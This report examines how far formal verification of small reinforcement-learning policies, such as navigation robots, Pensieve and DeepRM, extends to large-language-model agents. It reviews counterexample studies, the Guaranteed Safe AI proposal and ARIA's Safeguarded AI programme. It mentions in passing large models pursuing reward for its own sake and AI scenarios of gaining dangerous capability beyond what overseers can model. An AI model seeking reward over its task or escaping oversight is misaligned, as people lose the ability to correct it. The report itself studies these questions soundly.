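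AI systems refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. OpenAI released a refutation on October 26, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) says that it came with a proof checked by the program Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. The title means that the exponent in the running time grows more slowly than the number of variables n.

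Papers can no longer cite the hypothesis to argue that every verifier must take exponential time on some networks. Verification is still NP-complete, however, and nobody knows whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms. An algorithm can also be faster than exponential but slower than polynomial. One that takes 2^√n steps would still need about 10³⁰ steps for n = 10,000.

A faster algorithm for 3-SAT also wouldn't necessarily make verification faster. A verifier that used it would have to turn all of the network's arithmetic into clauses, with variables for the digits in each multiplication. Two neighbouring layers of 256 neurons have 65,536 weights between them, so the 3-SAT problem would have far more variables than the network has neurons. Solving it could take longer than trying every combination of "on" and "off" neurons. The run times in this section come from existing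 solvers, so the refutation doesn't change them.

### The distance to AI agents

The table compares the controllers in ARCH-COMP 2025 and the database and video networks in VNN-COMP 2026 with Kimi K2 Thinking, a language model for agents. The Chinese company Moonshot released the model with public weights in November 2025 and has since replaced it. According to Moonshot, it has about a trillion parameters, reads up to about 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row.

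| | ARCH-COMP controllers | Database and video networks | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | at most 1,000 neurons | up to 37 million parameters | about 1 trillion parameters |
| Input | at most 12 numbers | up to 308 numbers | up to about 256,000 tokens |
| Consecutive decisions | mostly 10 to 50 | 1 | 200 to 300 tool calls |

The difference is larger than the last row shows, because a language model runs once for every token it writes. If each tool call took 100 tokens, 200 calls would take 20,000 runs, and a bounded check would need a copy of the network for each run.

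Language models also differ in design because they use attention, a mechanism that weighs the earlier parts of the input against each other. Attention relies on softmax, so splitting the neurons into "on" and "off" cases no longer reduces the problem to linear inequalities. Verifiers can replace softmax with upper and lower bounds, but this loses precision. One set of questions in VNN-COMP covers two image classifiers with attention. Its proposers kept the classifiers small, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, because networks with attention are hard to verify.

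In their survey, Marzari and colleagues list attention, memory and groups of agents among the open problems for verifying learned policies. A policy with memory acts on its whole history, so a proof should cover exactly the memory contents that real histories can produce. The survey describes computing this set as intractable. Standard methods also include contents that no history produces, which leads to spurious counterexamples. For groups, the number of joint situations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Separate proofs about each agent may not be enough, since two carts can both stay 1 m from the wall and still hit each other.

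The survey also found no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification of these policies, which makes progress hard to measure. ARCH-COMP comes closest, but its organisers still describe the properties in a plain text file, and many of its controllers were trained to imitate another controller instead of by reinforcement learning. A new version of the VNN-COMP file format may help because it can express properties that involve several runs of the same network.

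### Which gaps more computing could close

Faster computers and better algorithms can close part of the gap in network size, as the results for ACAS Xu show. Unless someone finds an inductive proof that avoids long searches, they would help less with the number of steps, because each further decision multiplies the computation needed. An agent's memory and attention are also partly problems of scale, since today's tools handle both in small networks.

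A faster solver would not help when a network's inputs have no fixed meaning. One of Aurora's inputs is always the latest latency ratio, so a researcher can translate "delays are low" into a range for that number. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and no known range of those numbers corresponds to "the user has asked the agent not to delete anything". A researcher therefore cannot write that instruction as the condition P of the query.

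The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP illustrates the difference. It is about verifying classifiers that recognise certain kinds of sentences, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which a small network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies. For each sentence, the researchers generated variants with typos, changed words or different phrasing, and took the smallest box that contained the numbers for all of them. The solver has to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

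Two tools answered all 1,080 of these questions, with a limit of 20 seconds each. They proved the property in 418 cases and found counterexamples in the other 662. But each proof covers a box of numbers, and a new paraphrase of the same sentence may fall outside it. Some points in the box may also match no sentence, so a counterexample may be spurious. The proof also leaves out the language model that turns sentences into numbers. The computation is already easy here, but there is no reliable connection between the box and the sentences that people care about.

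### Making the problem smaller

Abstraction is one way to extend these proofs to huge networks. It replaces the network with a simpler model that allows everything the network does. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Researchers approximated it with a set of linear formulas plus a margin of error, and showed that the network's output always stays within that margin in 59 of 60 regions. A multi-step proof could then use the formulas in place of the network, with a wider margin in the remaining region.

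Even in this example, the researchers had to simplify the input. They put an image generator in front of the controller, so the query has four inputs (the aircraft's position and heading, and two numbers for variations in the scene) instead of thousands of pixels. The result therefore holds for images the generator can produce, and a real camera may capture others.

An abstraction can also be too coarse. Mandal, Amir and colleagues tried one on a version of the docking problem in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024). They divided the spacecraft's positions and velocities into cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another if a single step could lead there. If the arrows never form a loop and no arrow leaves the grid, the spacecraft must eventually reach its goal. They kept finding loops, even after dividing the cells further. A loop blocks the proof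 even if the spacecraft can't actually follow it. This can happen because one arrow may lead to a different point in a cell from the point where the next arrow starts.

Another option is to verify only part of a system. The safeNLP proposal suggests using small verified networks as filters that screen what a larger model receives. A proof about a filter takes much less computation than one about the whole system, and it remains valid when someone replaces the larger model. But the proof covers only what the filter does, so the larger model can still respond badly to anything that gets through. The safeguard in the highway study could do more because it made the final decision on every action and had a precise rule for which actions to block.

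The most successful approach so far is to design the network for verification from the start. Mandal and colleagues began with a docking controller that had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Verifying it took a long time and often produced counterexamples. In one, the spacecraft moved steadily away from its goal for many steps before turning round.

The team then cut each hidden layer to 20 neurons and switched to ReLU. They also removed two inputs and changed the reward to use the same distance measure as the property they wanted to prove. Training runs started within 5 m of the goal instead of 150 m.

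A k-induction proof for the new controller shows that, after some number of steps, the spacecraft is either closer to its goal or slower by at least a fixed amount. Speed can't fall below zero, so the spacecraft can't slow down forever without getting closer. The proof divided the space into 71 regions, needed values of k between 1 and 12, and took about four hours of running time in total. The slowest region took 72 minutes, and half took less than two seconds.

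The result shows that the spacecraft eventually starts to move towards its goal, but it doesn't rule out the spacecraft turning away again before it docks. The team leaves a proof of docking to future work. The argument also depends on the spacecraft staying within the positions and velocities they checked (up to 25 m and 0.2 m/s in each direction), which the property doesn't guarantee. The team reports that a different method, which trains the controller together with a certificate network, gave both safety and liveness guarantees for the same docking problem.

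ARCH-COMP allows a cleaner comparison because it included two controllers of the same size for the same navigation task. One was trained in the ordinary way, on single states, and the other on whole sets of states. CORA, one of the competing tools, took 423 seconds to verify the first controller and 2 seconds to verify the second. Two other tools could verify only the second.

Training of this kind can reduce performance. VNN-COMP includes image classifiers trained so that small changes to an image provably don't change the answer. The standard version classifies 84% of unaltered images correctly when trained to withstand changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 in every pixel, and 57% when trained to withstand changes of up to 8. It is unknown whether a language model could stay useful under such training, and the networks that have benefited so far are tiny by comparison.

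AI can also reduce the work of verification. Over two months, an AI system directed by two researchers wrote the code for Vibecheck, the tool that came second at VNN-COMP 2026. In the main track it answered 3,108 of 3,373 questions, compared with 3,164 for the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. AI systems could also propose invariants, which are hard to find but often much easier to check. None of this would give meaning to the boxes in safeNLP, but it could make it possible to verify larger controllers and longer runs. More people would also rely on solvers whose code no human has read closely. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a certificate for every UNSAT answer, which would make it less important who or what wrote the solver.

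## What the counterexamples reveal about rewards and specifications

Limits on size and horizon hinder proofs more than refutations, because a single run that violates a property refutes it. The methods may therefore be more useful for finding faults than for certifying safety. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest that a counterexample can show that a policy needs more training, serve as training data, or show where a hand-written rule should override the network.

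A counterexample might also expose a mistake by the designers. A reward bug is a fault in the training reward that makes unwanted behaviour score at least as well as wanted behaviour. This differs from reward-seeking in large models, where a model learns to pursue a high score for its own sake. A specification bug is a property, start state or environment model that does not match what the designers intended. The published studies contain many faults, but few look like reward bugs when one calculates the rewards.

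### 780 navigation policies

The largest set of results comes from *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022). The team trained policies for the Turtlebot 3, a small robot that has to reach a target without using a map. The network's inputs are seven laser distance measurements, taken 30 degrees apart, and the direction and distance of the target. It has two hidden layers of 16 neurons and chooses between moving 5 cm forward and turning 30 degrees left or right. The team used three standard training algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO) and kept 260 policies from each, all with a success rate of at least 96% in training.

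They then checked six properties of every policy. Three require the robot not to drive into a nearby obstacle (straight ahead, slightly left or slightly right) when it could turn away. The other three require it not to turn on the spot forever, whether by alternating right and left or by circling in one direction. A full circle takes 12 decisions. The team matched the angle between the lasers to the angle of a turn, so each turn shifts the readings by exactly one place and the query needs no map.

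| Properties | Decisions per query | Violation found | No clear violation exists | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of collision | 1 | 2,126 | 214 | 0 |
| Alternating turns | 2 | 619 | 160 | 1 |
| Circling left or right | 12 | 293 | 816 | 451 |

Of the 780 policies, 778 violated at least one property and 752 violated at least one of the collision properties. The two with no violations were both trained with PPO. One moves towards an obstacle slightly more than 0.42 m away. The other never moves towards an obstacle within 0.88 m, which makes it safer in one sense, but it may fail to reach a target near a wall. The team also ran policies on a real robot and confirmed that the ones with violations misbehaved.

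The column "no clear violation exists" is weaker than a proof of safety. To compare the three algorithms fairly, the team counted a collision only if "forward" beat the other actions by a set margin, which was larger than the gap in 75% of sampled decisions. For loops, they divided this margin by the number of steps. The two surviving policies could therefore still drive into an obstacle when the scores are close, and the true number of violations may be higher than 3,038.

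### Proofs and refutations compared

The next table adds the networking studies. Kazak and colleagues published their study in 2019, and both 2021 studies come from the whiRL project. Custard is an earlier congestion controller by Aurora's designers.

| Study | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: DeepRM, Pensieve, Custard | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2021, whiRL: Aurora, Pensieve, DeepRM | 1 | 6 | 3 |
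| 2021, whiRL 2.0: the same three systems | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2022: navigation, six properties of 780 policies | 1,190, with the margin | 3,038 | 452 |

For the networking systems, "undecided" means that the search found no violation up to its limit. For example, the search found no state in which Custard, alone on a link, keeps its rate forever even though the link has room for more. But that search covered only the simplest kind of loop. The four proofs for whiRL 2.0 include the disputed one about Aurora raising its rate.

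Refutations outnumber proofs in every study except whiRL 2.0, which mostly tried to prove properties that the earlier tool had left open. These ratios don't estimate how often learned policies fail in general, because the researchers chose the properties, several properties appear in more than one study, and the navigation policies all share one reward and one network shape.

### From a counterexample to its cause

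A solver returns a sequence of states without an explanation. Someone who wants to fix the problem can narrow down the cause in four steps:

1. Replay the counterexample on the network that will run, including any override rules. If the violation disappears, suspect the encoding, the solver or a mix-up between networks.
2. Check whether each step could happen in the real environment. If one could not, the counterexample is spurious and the environment model is too wide.
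3. Add up the training reward for this run, and for a run from the same start in which the policy does what the property requires.
4. If the required behaviour scores higher, the reward already favours it and the fault lies in training, or in what the network can observe. If it does not, decide which behaviour people actually want. If they want what the property requires, the reward is wrong. If they would prefer what the policy did, the property is wrong.

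Training maximises the average reward, and a policy's actions can't depend on what happens later. The comparison in step 3 should therefore cover all the situations the network can't distinguish, weighted by how often they occur, since a single run gives only a first approximation.

### Pensieve on a fast connection

In the runs that the whiRL search found, Pensieve downloads the first chunk of a short video at the default quality and picks the lowest quality for all the others, although every download is fast. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the heavy penalty for stalls in Pensieve's reward causes this behavior, and they suggest a stronger incentive to use the available bandwidth.

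Replaying these runs requires the retrained version of Pensieve that the team checked. The transition relation, as the paper describes it, shifts the download history and counts down the remaining chunks, but it does not connect the amount of buffered video to the download times. Ruling out a spurious run would therefore also require recomputing the buffer at each step.

For the comparison of rewards, Dethise, Canini and Narodytska, in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, describe the reward as rising with quality and falling with stalls and changes of quality. In the linear version that Pensieve's designers published, the reward for each chunk is

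q − 4.3 × (seconds of stalling) − |q − previous q|,

where q is the bitrate in megabits per second. The lowest quality is 0.3, the default is 0.75 and the highest is 4.3.

In the run with k = 8, eight chunks at the lowest quality score 8 × 0.3 = 2.4. Subtracting 0.45 for the initial drop from 0.75 to 0.3 leaves 1.95. The alternative's score depends on the connection speed. The table assumes a steady connection, four-second chunks and four seconds of video in the buffer at the start.

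| Download time of a lowest-quality chunk | Steady alternative | Stalling | Score of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 4.3 throughout | none | 30.85 |
| 1 s | 1.2 throughout | none | 9.15 |
| 1.6 s | 0.75 throughout | none | 6.00 |
| 3.9 s | 0.75 throughout | 46 s | −191.8 |

A counterexample like the one in the last row would reveal a bug in the specification. Under the property, a connection is good if every chunk downloads in less than four seconds, but here the chunks do so only because they are of the lowest quality. Any higher quality would stall the video, so Pensieve would be right to keep choosing the lowest.

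Eliyahu and colleagues write that Pensieve could have chosen higher resolutions given the inputs in their counterexamples, which suggests that these cases belong in the other rows. In those rows, higher quality causes no stalls and scores at least three times as much, and the stalling penalty does not affect either score, however large it is. The reward in these runs already favours what the authors want, so by the definition above there is no reward bug.

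Their guess about how the policy learned may still be right. Going from 0.3 to 0.75 adds 0.45 to the reward for each chunk, while one second of stalling subtracts 4.3. On an unsteady connection, the higher quality is therefore worth choosing only if it causes less than about a tenth of a second of stalling per chunk. Training on many unsteady connections could make the policy cautious on steady ones too. Such caution is reasonable after a single fast download, which gives little information about the connection, but harder to defend after eight. Another possible cause is the length of the video. If the training videos were all longer, the policy was never trained on one with a single chunk played and eight left. Retraining with a smaller stalling penalty, or with short videos, and repeating the query would show which explanation is right.

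An older result is easier to diagnose. Kazak and colleagues examined how Pensieve handles the last chunk of a video, with a well-filled buffer and a history of fast downloads at the highest quality. They ran 160 queries with different download times, and in 55 of the counterexamples Pensieve picked the lowest quality. Under the linear formula, the highest quality scores 4.3 for that chunk, and the lowest scores 0.3 − 4.0 = −3.7. Only a stall of almost two seconds would cancel out that 8-point difference, and the full buffer makes one unlikely. There are also no later chunks to save the buffer for. The reward clearly favours the highest quality, and the policy failed to learn to choose it.

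Dethise and colleagues examined Pensieve's habit of hardly ever picking the 1.2 megabits per second quality, which earlier researchers had noticed in recorded runs. They proved that if the last four measured speeds were all exactly 1.2, no values of the other inputs make that quality the most likely choice. The original Pensieve still picks it occasionally, because it draws its choice at random. The property they proved is a fault, so a proof about a policy does not always show that the policy behaves well.

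### DeepRM and the second job

Amir and colleagues showed that the earlier counterexamples for the job scheduler DeepRM were typical of its behavior, not rare accidents. Their solver proved in a few seconds that whenever five identical jobs fill the queue, the network scores starting job 2 above waiting, whatever the load on the cluster. Another job may score higher than job 2, but the policy never waits with such a queue, even when the cluster is full and it should wait.

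The first whiRL paper's list of properties and its description of the proof differ on which DeepRM property was proved, and the theorem also helps settle this. The listed property, about five small jobs, must hold if waiting never wins with five identical jobs in the queue, provided that both teams used the same weights. The description, about a single large job and an empty cluster, matches a property that Kazak and colleagues had verified in 2019, so it is probably left over from that paper. The property about small jobs failed in 2019, but that study used the network released by DeepRM's designers, while the later one used a retrained version.

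How serious the habit is depends on what the scheduler does with an order it cannot carry out. If it ignores the order and moves to the next time step, choosing job 2 on a full cluster has the same effect as waiting and would earn the same reward. The fault would then lie in the property, which distinguishes between the two actions. If the scheduler returns an error or loses the job, the fault lies in the policy. Replaying the counterexample in the complete scheduler, not just the network, would show which is the case.

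Kazak and colleagues also found that DeepRM's network reads some values that exist only to draw a picture of the cluster, so infinitely many inputs describe the same load. Changing only those values can turn a good decision into a bad one. This problem comes from the designers giving the network inputs that should not affect its decisions, not from the reward or the property.

### One reward, three training algorithms

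The navigation study allows a cleaner test of the reward because all 780 policies had the same one. At each step, the robot earned three times the distance it had moved toward the target, minus 0.001. Reaching the target added 1 point, and a collision subtracted 1 point.

Turning on the spot makes no progress, so it earns a reward of −0.001 per step. Training weighted each step's reward at 99% of the previous step's, so turning for ever earns a total of −0.1, which is worse than reaching the target but better than a collision. If we ignore the small rewards for progress, turning for ever is better than trying to reach the target only when the attempt has less than a 45% chance of success. These policies succeeded far more often than that in training, and the loop queries required at least one free direction. The reward therefore discourages both the loops and the collisions.

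The violation rates still differed widely between training algorithms. With an obstacle slightly to the left, 259 of the 260 DDQN policies could drive into it, compared with 196 of the PPO policies. Reinforce had the fewest violations for alternating turns, with 145 against 214 for PPO and 260 for DDQN. When Reinforce policies circled, they circled right in 120 of 125 cases, although the reward treats left and right alike. These differences must come from the training. The team also converted the PPO and Reinforce policies, which normally draw their actions at random, into deterministic ones. With random draws, a robot would sooner or later leave most of these loops.

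Longer training may not help, though the evidence is limited to six properties of two networks. Eliyahu and colleagues repeated their checks while they trained Aurora for seven episodes and Pensieve for ten. The two Aurora properties that held at the end already held after the first episode, and the other two never held. The Pensieve property that held at the end also appeared very early. The team hypothesizes that the rewards penalize a few situations very heavily, so the networks quickly learn to avoid those and may never learn the rest.

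In the navigation study, policies also sometimes lost properties they had gained earlier in training. The team saved each policy at five stages of training, for 52 random seeds per algorithm, and counted how often a policy that had stopped circling at one stage could circle again at a later one. This happened 21 times with DDQN, 10 times with Reinforce and once with PPO. Passing a check halfway through training is therefore weak evidence about the finished policy, and the last check has to use the final weights.

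### Whether testing would find the same faults

Testing often takes less effort than verification, so these refutations support using verification only if testing would have missed them. Amir, Corsi and colleagues compared the solver with a gradient search, which starts from one input and changes it step by step towards a violation. The search found 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations (67%), with a much higher rate for Reinforce policies (88%) than for DDQN policies (53%).

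The comparison somewhat understates what testing can do. The search ran only once per query, starting from the middle of the allowed range, and stopped after 40 steps, so more starting points would probably have found more violations. Rejecting a bad policy also takes only one violation. No policy has more than three collision violations, so the search found at least one in 474 or more of the 752 policies that could collide, and perhaps in nearly all of them. But it could not show that a policy has no violations.

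Rare failures are harder to find by testing. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) studied decision-tree policies, which are easier to verify than neural networks. In one task, CartPole, the policy earns a point for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its area, so the reward completely covers the safety property. *VESPA* tried to prove that each of six policies with nearly the maximum score was safe for 200 steps. It failed for all six, and the proof for one policy covered only 27 steps. All six were proved safe for 10 steps, the horizon of an earlier proof about CartPole.

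The verifier over-approximates what a policy can do, so failing to find a proof does not show that the policy is faulty. But for two of the policies, the team found real runs that fail. One of them failed from only 12 of 100 million random starts. A test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 0.01% chance of catching that failure, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 25 million runs.

This example supports both verification and testing. Ordinary testing would have missed the fault, but the team confirmed it by running an enormous number of tests. Mass sampling can find faults about as well as a solver when each simulated run takes almost no compute, but not on a physical robot. Sampling and verification also work well together. In the highway study, the researchers used the verifier's results to decide where to sample for crashes.

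### Training on the counterexamples

Several teams feed the verifier's results back into training. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) presents Reintrainer, which alternates between training and verification. When a property fails, Reintrainer measures by how much. For example, if the output should be positive whenever the input is, a search over weaker versions of the property might show that the network guarantees only an output above −5, and after more training, one above −2. Reintrainer turns this gap into a penalty that grows with the size of the violation. For properties over several steps, it also spreads the penalty over the steps that led to the violation.

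The team tested Reintrainer on six control tasks with one property each. Three of these properties concern a single decision. Reintrainer's final policies satisfied all six properties, while ordinary training satisfied three. Trainify, an earlier method that divides the state space more finely wherever a counterexample appears, also satisfied three. In the team's results table, Reintrainer's policies have a clear reward advantage over ordinary training on only one task, although the team says they earn significantly more reward than the others in all cases. Two tasks are ties, and the differences on the other three are well within normal variation.

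Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that their changes to the reward do not change which policy is best. If the proof is right, Reintrainer can correct faults in training but cannot be relied on to correct a reward bug, because a policy that violates the property but is best under the original reward would still be best afterwards. They add that the method may fall short on more complicated properties, and that it needs a model of the environment for properties that span several steps.

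VESPA uses counterexamples to choose where training episodes start. Starting from the violating state would be useless because the pole has already fallen, so the method goes back ten steps and starts there. Half of the episodes start from these earlier states and the rest start normally. To find out how much the counterexamples contribute, König and colleagues ran the same cycle of training and verification without them.

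| | Before | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: average number of steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Mountain car: runs that ended with a full proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |

In the mountain car task, a car has to build up momentum to get out of a valley within 200 steps. The counterexamples helped in both this task and CartPole, where two rounds with them achieved as much as ten without. But most of the improvement also appeared without them, so it came from further training and from keeping a new policy only if it did at least as well in verification. No CartPole run produced a proof for all 200 steps, and most stopped because the verifier ran out of memory.

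A policy can also get worse in ways the property does not cover. The average CartPole score, which counts up to 500 steps, fell from 496 to 423 after retraining with counterexamples and to 477 after retraining without them. König and colleagues think the scores probably fell because the practice runs ended at step 200. The retrained policies had longer proofs even though they balanced the pole for less time, and a verifier that checks only the first 200 steps cannot detect later failures.

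## What carries over to AI agents built on large language models

The policies in the previous sections steer carts, schedule jobs and set sending rates. None of them reads email or edits files. Someone who cites proofs about them in a discussion of AI agents is making at least one of these inferences:

- A proof about a small policy is evidence that a large agent behaves well too.
- The method behind the proof will one day work on large agents.
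- Small verified parts make a larger, unverified system safer.

Each inference needs different support, and the small-policy results help some of them much more than others.

### From one network to another

A proof about one network is evidence about another only if the property holds for a reason that both networks share, such as the reward or the training method. Even between small policies with much in common, properties mostly fail to carry over. Copies of Aurora trained on the same data earned similar rewards, but the situations in which they failed to slow down differed from copy to copy. The 780 navigation policies shared a reward and a network shape, but only two had no violations. A proof about one of those two is poor evidence about the other 778, so it is hardly evidence at all about a language model with different inputs, training and design.

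Counterexamples carry over somewhat better because they support a more modest claim. Navigation policies that succeeded in at least 96% of training runs could still drive into a nearby obstacle, so a policy can have a high average score and still break a simple rule. That argument does not depend on the size of the network, so it is also a reason not to accept an agent's benchmark score as evidence that the agent follows a rule. It does not show how often agents break rules.

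### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the best-known plan for extending formal guarantees to powerful AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers can miss serious failures and conditions in use may differ from those in the tests. They want developers to provide quantitative guarantees, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must. Three components produce the guarantee, and each has a counterpart in the small proofs.

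| Guaranteed Safe AI | Small proofs | What the proposal adds |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Environment model | probabilities, doubt about the model itself, models that AI helps to write |
| Safety specification | Property | limits on the probability of harm, ideally chosen by collective deliberation |
| Verifier | Solver | bounds on probabilities, and estimates that improve with more computation |

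The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the safety specification, if feasible by over-approximation.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Levels for world models run from 0 (no world model) to 5 (the property holds in every possible world). Levels for specifications run from 0 to 7, where level 7 covers everything people might want. Levels for verifiers run from 0 to 10, and strong guarantees need level 8 or higher.

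The proof that Aurora eventually slows down would rank surprisingly high on two of the three scales. It assumes nothing about the link, which is close to level 5 for the world model, and a formal proof is level 9 for the verifier. The property it proves is hand-written and limited, which is level 3 for the specification. The theorem ensures only that the rate falls at some point during heavy loss, perhaps by a tiny amount. A system can reach high levels for its world model and verifier because its designers chose a specification that requires very little.

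Under the proposal, the guarantee can cover an AI system's output instead of the system itself, so nobody has to analyse a trillion parameters. For example, a language model might translate a program from C to Rust, and a verifier would then prove that the two programs do the same thing. The world model would need only the permitted inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. Guaranteeing that a chatbot never gives harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. They acknowledge that this needs a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network, which a formula for deception also needs and lacks.

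They also provide a simple calculation for a world model that may be wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For an agent that makes 300 tool calls in a row, a mismatch probability ε of 0.1% per call gives only a 74% chance of a run with no mismatches. Raising that chance to 99% requires an ε of about 1 in 30,000. Showing with 95% confidence that ε is that low would take about 90,000 independent recorded steps with no mismatches.

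The formula also requires ε to hold at every step the policy might reach, whatever has happened before. An average over ordinary use is not enough, because an agent's own actions can take it into unusual situations where the model is least accurate. The network in the highway study looked safe in ordinary simulation but crashed in almost every run once the other cars braked more often.

### The dispute over the world model

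Critics of the proposal mostly object to the world model. A proof is about symbols, they argue, so a guarantee about the physical world is only as good as the model that connects the two. The most serious threats, such as engineered viruses and mass manipulation, involve human bodies and minds, so the model would have to include those. Nobody can build such a model today. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated a deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, while a human body has trillions of more complicated cells. Even with perfect equations, someone would have to measure the starting state of everything in the model. Critics expect AI to help much more with finding proofs than with modelling and measurement.

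Supporters reply that a world model has to allow for everything that can happen, but need not predict exactly what will. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours, without saying which is most likely, and requiring the verifier to check them all. They also propose some much narrower guarantees than the critics have in mind, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If experts supply a list of prohibited sequences, checking each order against it requires no model of the human body.

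The reply about DNA works for a list of known pathogens, but the same paper also describes a hypothetical AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set bound. That would take more than a list, so the critics' objection to this more ambitious version still stands.

The small-policy studies show a drawback of the reply about over-approximation. A model that included missing laser rays would have described the racing car's hallway better, but the verified controllers violate the property in that model. The problem is more extreme when an agent deals with people. If the model allows a person to do anything at all after receiving a message, then "nobody comes to harm" is false for every agent, even one that sends no messages, because the person might hurt someone anyway. To prove anything useful, researchers have to limit how people in the model respond,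 and critics doubt that anyone can justify such a limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that many scenarios in which people lose control of AI assume it can carry out complicated plans reliably. They infer that if AI can become that dangerous, the world must be predictable enough for people to model accurately. The collision-avoidance study by Bak and Tran suggests a weakness in this argument. They found real failures using a model in which the other aircraft always flew straight, because one path to a collision is enough to show a danger. To prove safety, they would have needed a model that also covered turns, sensor noise and delays. Similarly, an AI system needs to understand only one path to its goal, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every path. The system could therefore become dangerous well before anyone could model the world completely enough to rule the danger out.

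In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes the related objection that the three components only move the problem. Anyone who receives a proof still has to be convinced that the world model matches the world and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers work on the threats directly, by listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or would not happen.

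Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The racing-car study supports both sides. The guarantee failed where Hatfield-Dodds would expect, because the model did not match the real hallway. But because the model was explicit, the researchers could trace the crashes to one assumption and measure how often it failed. This analysis came after the crashes, so the explicit model helped explain the failure but did not prevent it. Monitoring can sometimes catch a mismatch earlier, although a strict monitor may raise too many alarms to be useful, as in the highway study.

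Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools, and that a proof's conclusions are irrelevant if it treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact. The published reply to the size objection is that a verifier can check the output instead of the weights. The evidence from small policies supports the size objection. It does not support so broad a claim about rounding, because a property proved with enough margin still holds when the outputs shift slightly.

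Other objections are about economics and incentives. Some people want AI to write verified software to replace generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds expects such software to lose to machine learning at the tasks where machine learning is strongest. Limiting AI to being a tool would not last either, because anyone can ask the tool for the best next action, carry it out, and repeat. Supporters answer that developers can keep using machine learning as long as a "gatekeeper" checks a proof before any output takes effect.

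Some critics add that supporters cite well-understood systems such as power grids to show that guarantees are feasible, but general-purpose AI to show that they are urgently needed. Supporters reply that they do not expect to guarantee the safety of open-ended chatbots, and that securing infrastructure would limit the damage any AI system could do. Experiments on carts and congestion controllers cannot settle these questions.

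### Where the programme stands in 2026

The largest practical attempt is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

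The plan has since changed considerably. One part was to develop specialised AI that could write the models and proofs. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ARIA stopped this part shortly before applications closed because general-purpose models were likely to acquire many of the same abilities anyway. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million moved from this work to tools for modelling and verification. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

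ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to its web page, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. Safeguards reduce the risk less if people can also get such AI without them. The first round of physical projects continues, and the programme ends in late 2027.

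ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure to model physical systems, so the change does not show that the critics were right. But it does make a strong test of their main objection less likely in the near future. In such a test, an AI system would run something like part of a power grid under a quantitative guarantee, long enough to compare the guarantee with the results.

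Cybersecurity is also where the critics' objection is weakest, because software runs on machines that people designed and can describe precisely. Ammann points to an earlier American defence programme in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. The effort of writing such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the software, and those running the current programme hope AI can reduce it.

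This plan still includes research on small policies, such as work on systems with neural controllers and on certificates that one network learns and a small checker verifies. But a proof about software that an AI system wrote, or about the computer it runs on, does not establish what the system will do with its tools.

### What researchers check in agents today

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safety rules for agents. The formal checks they describe apply to plans, tool calls and the workflows that connect them, and not to the weights of the language model. (They left out research on verifying networks that has no application to agent plans, so the review is not a count of such work.)

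One of the systems, AgentVerify, checks an agent without analyzing the network. It describes the agent as a set of stages with rules for moving between them, and treats the language model as a component whose choices are unpredictable. This over-approximates the policy, whereas the proofs about small policies used the exact policy and over-approximated only the environment. The model's size does not affect the check because the model is not in the query. But the proof also cannot use anything the model has learned, so it can establish a property only if the surrounding program enforces that property.

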